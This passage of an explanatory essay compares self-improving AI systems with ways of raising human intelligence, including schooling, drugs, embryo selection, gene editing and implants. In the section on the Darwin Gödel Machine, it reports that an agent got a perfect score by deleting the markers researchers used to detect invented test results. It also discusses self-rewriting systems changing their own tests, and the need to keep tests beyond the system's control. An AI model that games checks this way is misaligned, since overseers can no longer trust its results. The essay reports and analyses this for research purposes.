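The evidence cited for the conjecture includes experiments in which models that revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds. Without outside information about which answers were right, the revisions often made the models' reasoning worse. These results fit the conjecture, but a simpler explanation is that the models lacked a good test of their answers. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could give a system such a test without giving it better knowledge of itself, and see whether it improves.

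### A program that rewrites itself

Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI did this in 2025 with a system they called the Darwin Gödel Machine. They named it after a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only when it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are hopelessly difficult in practice, so the researchers used tests instead. Their system improves coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit files and run commands. It repeats the following steps:

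1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and those with few descendants.
2. A language model reads records of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement.
3. The parent rewrites its own code to make the change.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

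The last step keeps designs that might be useful later. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in published software, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

The agents could read all the code they changed, but they could not read the parameters of the language model they ran on, which stayed fixed. They found better ways to use the model, such as more precise tools for editing files. This is a case of a system improving its own ability to improve, because an agent that programs better can also make better changes to itself. It is a small case, because the fixed model limited how far the agents could improve.

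Zhang and colleagues point out that the system depends on outside benchmarks. When the researchers asked it to stop agents from inventing results for tests they hadn't run, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

### AI systems as AI researchers

Besides programming well, an AI system that designs a new language model must be able to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. In October, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in *TasteVal* with eight new research tasks, including choosing training data, training small language models and making a model resist hostile prompts.

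In each task, the system being tested acts as the researcher. It describes experiments, and in every run the same second AI system writes the code and reports the results. The researcher can use one high-end chip for 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and gave them the same coder and the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

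The main measure is how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. If the expert's best result took 40 hours of computing and a model matches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it typically matched the best expert with less than half the computing. The figure is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

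The efficiency multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. At those rates, efficiency would increase eightfold in nine months, but final results would be only about 1.5 times as good. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect this pattern if each further improvement were harder to find.

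The models also did little that was new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' chosen solutions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. But none of the experts' solutions had a new component either, so the tasks may not have required one. The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

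In these tasks, Opus 5.5 studied other models from the outside, as human researchers do, and didn't need to understand itself. Jaffe and Sherburn, citing documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, write that AI agents reportedly already automate a large amount of AI research inside the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI know the most about this, but they also have an interest in how people see their progress.

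Jaffe and Sherburn also put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, which raised its estimated probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement will improve as fast in large-scale research as it did on their small tasks.

### Where outside tests run out

The Darwin Gödel Machine and TasteVal both suggest that a good test can replace much of the self-understanding that a designer was thought to need. Alexander's theorem doesn't apply to a designer that relies on tests, because it covers only designers who know that their successors believe nothing false. Such a designer may be able to test a successor more intelligent than itself, since checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one, and people can tell that a new chess program is better than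 the old one by having the two play each other. These examples weigh against the objection in the mailing-list post that an agent able to test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent, and that nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200.

Tests help less when nobody can say exactly what counts as better. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in versions of four tasks, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. The multipliers fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could have been chance. Yampolskiy notes that most changes to a general system make it better at some things and worse at others. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, someone has to decide which game matters more.

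Tests also become harder to repeat. Scoring a solution in TasteVal usually took less than ten minutes, but training a leading language model takes months and a huge number of chips, so nobody can try thousands of versions. A designer who could predict results would need fewer trials. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap in accuracy between a simple guess and the most accurate prediction that chance variation allows. If the current trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of that gap by about 2030. Knowing how a successor works would be another way to predict the effect of a change, and would be most useful when each trial takes the most time and computing power.

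Zhang and colleagues prove that a system able to rewrite all its code can also rewrite any test stored there. They conclude that people must keep the tests and safety rules somewhere the system can't change them. Even then, a test detects only the faults its makers thought of. Yampolskiy warns that errors too small to affect performance could pass from one generation to the next and build up until the system fails. Designers who understood the system could look for such errors directly.

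## How far human intelligence can be raised, and how soon

AI researchers can often test a change to a machine within minutes. Attempts to raise human intelligence take much longer to test, perhaps twenty years for those that start with an embryo. Most of the evidence is reported in IQ points. IQ tests have an average score of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130.

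### Schooling, drugs and electrical stimulation

Education has the best evidence behind it. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates from studies of more than 600,000 people. Children who score well tend to stay in education longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate what education does. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob therefore used only studies with some way round this problem:

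- Studies that compared people with similar scores on an earlier test found a gain of 1.2 points for each extra year of education.
- Studies of changes in the law found a gain of 2.1 points. In the 1960s, for example, Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in some districts before others.
- Studies of children born just before or just after the cut-off date for starting school found a gain of 5.2 points.

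The estimates averaged 3.4 points overall. The highest figure needs the most caution, because the children were only about ten when tested and nobody has checked whether their advantage lasted into adulthood. They also gained more on tests of school subjects, such as arithmetic, than on other tests. In the first two kinds of study, people still showed some benefit in their seventies or later.

Even the lowest figure may be too high. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect of higher education on intelligence in longitudinal data* (2024) questions whether higher education raises intelligence at all. Suppose two students get the same score at 18, but one of them had a bad day. That student is more able, and so is more likely to go to university and to score higher at 40, even if university makes no difference.

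Ritchie and Tucker-Drob know of no rigorous study of whether the gains from successive years of schooling add up, so multiplying 2.1 points by ten extra years to predict a gain of 21 points would be rash. Most people in rich countries already spend twelve years or more at school, so they have already had much of whatever gain schooling offers.

Drugs have smaller effects. In 2020 Carl Roberts and his colleagues combined the results of experiments in which healthy adults took a stimulant and then did mental tasks. Methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for attention disorders as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and modafinil, which keeps people awake, by 0.12. Dexamphetamine made no reliable difference. On the IQ scale, the first two effects would equal about three and two points. But the experiments measured skills such as recall and attention in the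 hours after a dose, not lasting changes in intelligence.

Elizabeth Bowman and her colleagues gave 40 people a harder test in 2023. Each had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a bag's weight limit. On the drugs, people tried harder and took longer, but chose less well. Those who had done better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug.

Electrical stimulation through the scalp has had mixed results. In 2015 Jared Horvath and his colleagues pooled studies of a weak direct current and found that a single session had no reliable effect on thinking. In 2023 Shrey Grover and his colleagues pooled 102 studies, covering 2,893 people, of alternating current tuned to the brain's own rhythms. They found modest to moderate improvements in memory, attention and reasoning, but most of the studies were small and tested people during the stimulation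 or soon afterwards.

A gain of three IQ points would move an average person from the middle of the population to above 58 per cent of it. That could be worth having, but it falls far short of an intelligence greater than any human's.

### Choosing among embryos

Couples who use IVF usually have several embryos to choose from, and companies now offer to rank them by expected intelligence. They use a polygenic score, which adds up the variants in an embryo's DNA that are associated with high test scores in large studies, weighting each by the strength of that association. A score that explains 5 per cent of the variance in IQ leaves the other 95 per cent unexplained.

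The expected advantage of the highest-scoring embryo over the average one is

15 × m × √(r²/2)

- 15 is the standard deviation of IQ.
- m depends on the number of embryos. It is how far above average, in standard deviations, one can expect the highest of that many random draws from a bell curve to be. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.
- r² is the share of the variance that the score explains. The formula halves it because the embryos have the same parents, so their scores have only about half the variance of scores in the general population.

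With ten embryos and a score that explains 5 per cent of the variance, the gain is 15 × 1.54 × √0.025, or about 3.65 IQ points. Using a thousand embryos would only about double that. A better score helps more, but it must explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, got similar results by simulating embryos from the genomes of real adults paired as couples. The best genetic score of the time explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. Choosing embryos by that score gave an average gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and about 2.5 with five, the usual number from one round of IVF.

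Genetic scores have improved since then, but part of their apparent accuracy can be misleading. Parents who carry variants associated with high test scores may also provide more books and better schools, so a genetic score may predict differences between families partly through upbringing. The upbringing part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between embryos that would grow up in the same home. The most relevant evidence therefore comes from comparing siblings.

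The newest such estimates come from researchers whose company has a commercial score. In 4,642 pairs of British siblings, they found that the score's effect within families was nearly nine tenths as large as in the general population. After allowing for the unreliability of the short tests the siblings had taken, they concluded that the score explains about 20 per cent of the variance in underlying ability. By the formula, the gain would be about 7 points with ten embryos and 5.5 with five, roughly twice what Karavani and colleagues found. The company has not published exactly how it built the score, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

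The claim is still plausible because it fits others' calculations of the most that common variants could give. For ten embryos, The Infinitesimal's sceptical article *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the upper limit at about 6 IQ points, and the more enthusiastic *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts it at 9.

Another company, Nucleus Genomics, advertises a much larger number. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), its model projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, as the headline of Komando's *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ…* (2026) suggests, the gain over an average embryo is about 7 points, half as much. The smaller figure is the relevant one for parents, because without the score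 they would be choosing more or less at random. Both figures come from the company's projections, not from measurements of children.

### What parents would actually get

An average gain is also a poor guide to any one child's IQ. Karavani and colleagues consider a favourable case, in which a score explains 15 per cent of the variance and average parents choose the best of ten embryos. The parents could expect a child with an IQ of 106, but the child's actual IQ could easily be anywhere from 88 to 125, with about a one in four chance of being below 100.

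The same team also studied height in 28 large families whose children had already grown up. Their score explained about 24 per cent of the variance in height, slightly more than the newest score reportedly explains for intelligence. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the siblings' average in five others.

Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 American children aged nine to eleven and found that two years of school affected their test results more than differences in their polygenic scores did.

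Selection for one trait can also affect others, because the same variant often has several effects. Karavani and colleagues warn that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a higher risk of autism and anorexia, although they are linked to a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders. The company researchers looked for such side effects in more than 5,000 American children and found mostly benefits, with no increase in autistic symptoms. But the children were nine or ten, and anorexia usually begins later.

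The first child born after this kind of screening is about six years old, so no company has results from adults yet. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes the method as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that the screening was not ready for clinical practice. In *Want a tall, smart child?* (2026), the fertility specialist Alex Polyakov argues that the tests can't deliver what companies promise and that the benefits are probably minimal.

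No federal law stops American companies from selling polygenic embryo selection. Live Science (2026) lists four that do, including Genomic Prediction, which Stephen Hsu co-founded. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes another, Herasight, whose laboratory screens embryos for height, longevity and IQ as well as disease. Much of Europe allows embryo testing only for serious medical conditions, and Israel and China don't permit selection for traits. British clinics can't choose embryos by IQ either, but the Guardian reported in December 2025 that some couples were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company that ranks the embryos.

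### Editing many genes at once

Selection can only use variants the parents have, but editing could add others. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated what might happen if doctors changed many variants in one embryo. Changing ten would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 per cent to under 0.6 per cent, and changing five would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. They didn't model intelligence, but they think editing could one day produce large changes in it too.

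Intelligence would be harder to change by gene editing than cholesterol. A handful of edits can lower cholesterol a great deal, because a few rare variants have large effects on it. Visscher and colleagues say that a variant typically shifts a trait by less than 1 per cent of a standard deviation, which for IQ means less than 0.15 points. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would take at least 100 successful edits.

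Each edit risks causing an error elsewhere in the genome, and the risks add up. If every edit had a 1 per cent chance of causing a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one among 100 edits would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Edits in the right place can also cause damage. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory in New York tried to repair a mutation that causes blindness, using human embryos and the standard CRISPR method, which cuts both strands of DNA. About half of the cuts went unrepaired, and embryos often lost all or much of the chromosome. Newer methods can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which should make them safer.

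Gene editing also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so a variant with no effect on intelligence may be associated with high test scores only because it sits near one that matters. Embryo selection doesn't require telling them apart, because the chosen embryo carries the whole stretch. An editor has to choose one variant, and changing the wrong one achieves nothing and may do harm. If two in every ten edits targeted the wrong variant, a trait such as blood pressure would change by a fifth less than expected. Editing therefore requires some biological understanding that selection doesn't, though far less than a theory of how the brain thinks.

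Visscher and colleagues guess that in about thirty years it may be possible to edit tens or hundreds of genetic variants. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied in the same journal that editing embryos to prevent disease is unsafe and unproven. Carmi had also worked on the 2019 study of embryo selection.

The law is a further obstacle. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison for creating the first gene-edited babies, which he announced in 2018. Dozens of countries ban the practice outright. The United States blocks it through the budget of its drug regulator, which since 2015 has not been allowed to consider applications. In 2025 three scientific bodies that work on gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. That year, two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would research embryo editing, and both said they aimed only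 to prevent disease.

### Many generations in a dish

Repeated selection might produce large changes without editing. It depends on making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells, and would work like this:

1. Technicians make a batch of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from these embryos and grow them into new eggs and sperm.
3. They combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make the next batch, and select again.
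4. After several rounds, a woman carries one of the final embryos.

Each round of embryo selection is in effect a generation, but it might take months instead of decades. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each round could raise IQ by up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten. As Karavani and colleagues point out, Shulman and Bostrom assumed a genetic score that captured everything genes contribute to intelligence, which no existing score comes close to doing.

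A weaker score would slow the process down and could also lead it to select for the wrong things. Selection favours embryos whose scores are too high by mistake as well as those with useful variants, and each round reshuffles the DNA, so markers become separated from the variants they stand for. Farmers who breed cattle this way can correct their scores by measuring the animals, and Ashby's chess machine learned from the results of its games. But no child would grow up between rounds of embryo selection, so the technicians would have only the score by which to judge whether they were still selecting for intelligence.

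In mice, scientists have turned stem cells into eggs that produced healthy pups, but human cells are proving harder. In 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon reported making 82 human eggs by putting the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs. After fertilisation, about 9 per cent developed for the usual five or six days, but they had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up one donated egg for each new one, so it couldn't supply thousands of embryos. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports that Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight treats lab-grown eggs and sperm as a priority, because even an accurate score helps little when there are few embryos to choose from.

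Visscher and colleagues estimate that an ordinary couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to gain one standard deviation in one round of selection. If the newest company score is as good as its makers say, the formula gives about 750, still far more than any couple could have without lab-grown eggs.

### A hundred standard deviations

In the most ambitious estimate, Hsu wrote in Nautilus that improving all the relevant variants at once would raise intelligence by very roughly 100 standard deviations, to an IQ of over 1,000. Such numbers come from simple arithmetic. If 5,000 variants mattered equally and each were present half the time, a person's total would be like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, because everyone has two copies of each stretch of DNA. The average would be 5,000 heads and the standard deviation 50, so all heads would be 100 standard deviations above the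 average.

Nobody has come near that total by chance, and nobody will. The calculation shows that human DNA contains far more variation than any one person displays. It assumes that the amount each variant adds does not depend on how many others a person has.

That assumption works well for the people geneticists have studied. Visscher and colleagues report that most genetic variation in humans and in laboratory selection experiments adds up in this way. But almost any relationship looks linear over a short enough range, and nearly all of the people studied are within a few standard deviations of the average.

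Height, which fits the simple model about as well as any human trait, shows what can go wrong. The standard deviation among men is about 6 centimetres, so a man 100 standard deviations above average would be nearly eight metres tall. With normal proportions, he would weigh about 86 times as much as an ordinary man, but his bones would have only about 19 times the cross-sectional area. Each square centimetre of bone would have to carry more than four times the load, and he couldn't stand up. Brains have limits too, such as the heat they produce and the time signals take to cross them, and nobody knows how close a very unusual set of variants would come to those limits.

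Farm animal breeding suggests that the linear relationship can hold over a wide range. Researchers raised chickens from a 1957 breed and a 2005 breed on the same feed, and at eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much. But Karavani and colleagues note that such breeding has caused serious health problems in chickens and dairy cows, and Visscher and colleagues warn that an embryo edited for an extreme change might not survive.

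Genetic methods could therefore plausibly produce people four or five standard deviations above average one day, but it would be unreasonable to plan on a hundred. About one person in 30,000 is already at least four standard deviations above average, or some 250,000 people alive today. Having many more of them could transform science, but their intelligence would still be within the range humans have already reached.

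### What implants do

Genetic methods can't help anyone who has already been born. Brain implants might, and some patients already benefit from them. By September 2025 Elon Musk's company Neuralink had implanted its device in twelve people with severe paralysis, who use it to control computers by thought. In 2024 Nicholas Card and his colleagues in California reported on a man with motor neurone disease whose speech few people could still understand. Their implant read signals from the part of his brain that controls speaking and turned them into text with about 97 per cent accuracy, at around 32 words a minute, which is about a fifth as fast as healthy people talk.

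These devices restore a way out of the brain for thoughts a person already has. A few others have affected thinking itself:

- In 2018 Robert Hampson and his colleagues recorded the patterns in epilepsy patients' brains when they remembered something correctly, then played the patterns back through electrodes. The patients' short-term memory improved by about 35 per cent.
- In 2023 Nicholas Schiff and his colleagues stimulated a region deep in the brains of five people who had never fully recovered from head injuries. On a test that involves joining up numbers and letters in order, they became about 32 per cent faster on average.

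All of these patients had an illness or an injury, and the implants restored some of what they had lost. Nobody has reported an implant that makes a healthy person better at reasoning.

Bostrom doubted that a faster connection between brain and computer would achieve much, and a more recent estimate supports him. In 2024 Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people take in about a billion bits a second through their senses but think and act at only about ten, whether they are typing, playing a video game or solving a Rubik's cube. If that is right, the limit is in the brain itself, and a faster connection wouldn't remove it. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that keyboards and steering wheels are hard to improve on as ways to communicate decisions. They also suspect that if scientists began to work out how brains store knowledge, AI researchers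 might use the partial findings before anyone had built a better implant.

### People working with AI

Vinge hoped that people and computers together would outdo either alone. In chess, they did for a while. In 2005 two amateurs from New Hampshire, using three ordinary computers, won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust and what to have it examine. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

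In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues at MIT pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People working with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Teams tended to gain when the people were better than the AI at the task and to lose when the AI was better. They also did better at creating things, such as text or pictures, than at making decisions.

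A team can gain little from a good adviser, as a trial with 50 American doctors shows. In 2024, Ethan Goh and his colleagues gave the doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those who couldn't scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors without it. The doctors often stuck to their first opinion when GPT-4's answer differed.

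People may do better with practice, and they can contribute more when the work is open-ended. Levent Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis together, with Alpöge steering the search. But Vaccaro's results suggest that such partnerships are useful for only a limited time in any one kind of work. They are most useful while the person can still tell when the machine is wrong. As the machine improves, the person corrects it less often and wrongly overrules it more often.

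### The timetable

Genetic methods take at least as long as a childhood. A person born from an embryo chosen today will be 20 in 2047. The dates for the other methods in this table are much less certain, because they depend on research that may fail.

| Method | Earliest use | First people aged 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among ordinary IVF embryos | Now | 2047 |
| Repeated selection with lab-grown eggs and sperm | About 2040, if the eggs and sperm work by 2035 and five years of safety tests are enough | About 2060 |
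| Editing a hundred or more variants | About 2055, on the estimate by Visscher and colleagues | About 2075 |

The second row is a guess, and probably optimistic. Hsu's forecast for editing was slightly more optimistic than the table's. He thought people would probably have begun to edit embryos for intelligence by 2050, so the first edited people would reach adulthood around 2070. Scientists rarely do their best work at 20, so enhanced people would usually need another five or ten years before they added much to research.

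More money could bring the earliest uses forward, and AI may speed up the genetics, but neither can make a child grow up faster. Cautious researchers would also want to see how the first enhanced children turned out before making larger changes, which would add another childhood to the wait. Methods that work on adults avoid this delay, but so far they raise IQ by a few points at most.

AI has advanced on a different timescale. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the best language models could write a few convincing paragraphs before becoming incoherent. A child conceived that month has just turned seven, and in that time AI has progressed to proving the Riemann hypothesis. If progress became three times slower, the next advance of that size would take about 23 years, and a child conceived today would be 22 when it arrived. For highly enhanced people to come first, AI would have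 to slow down much more than that, or governments would have to stop it.
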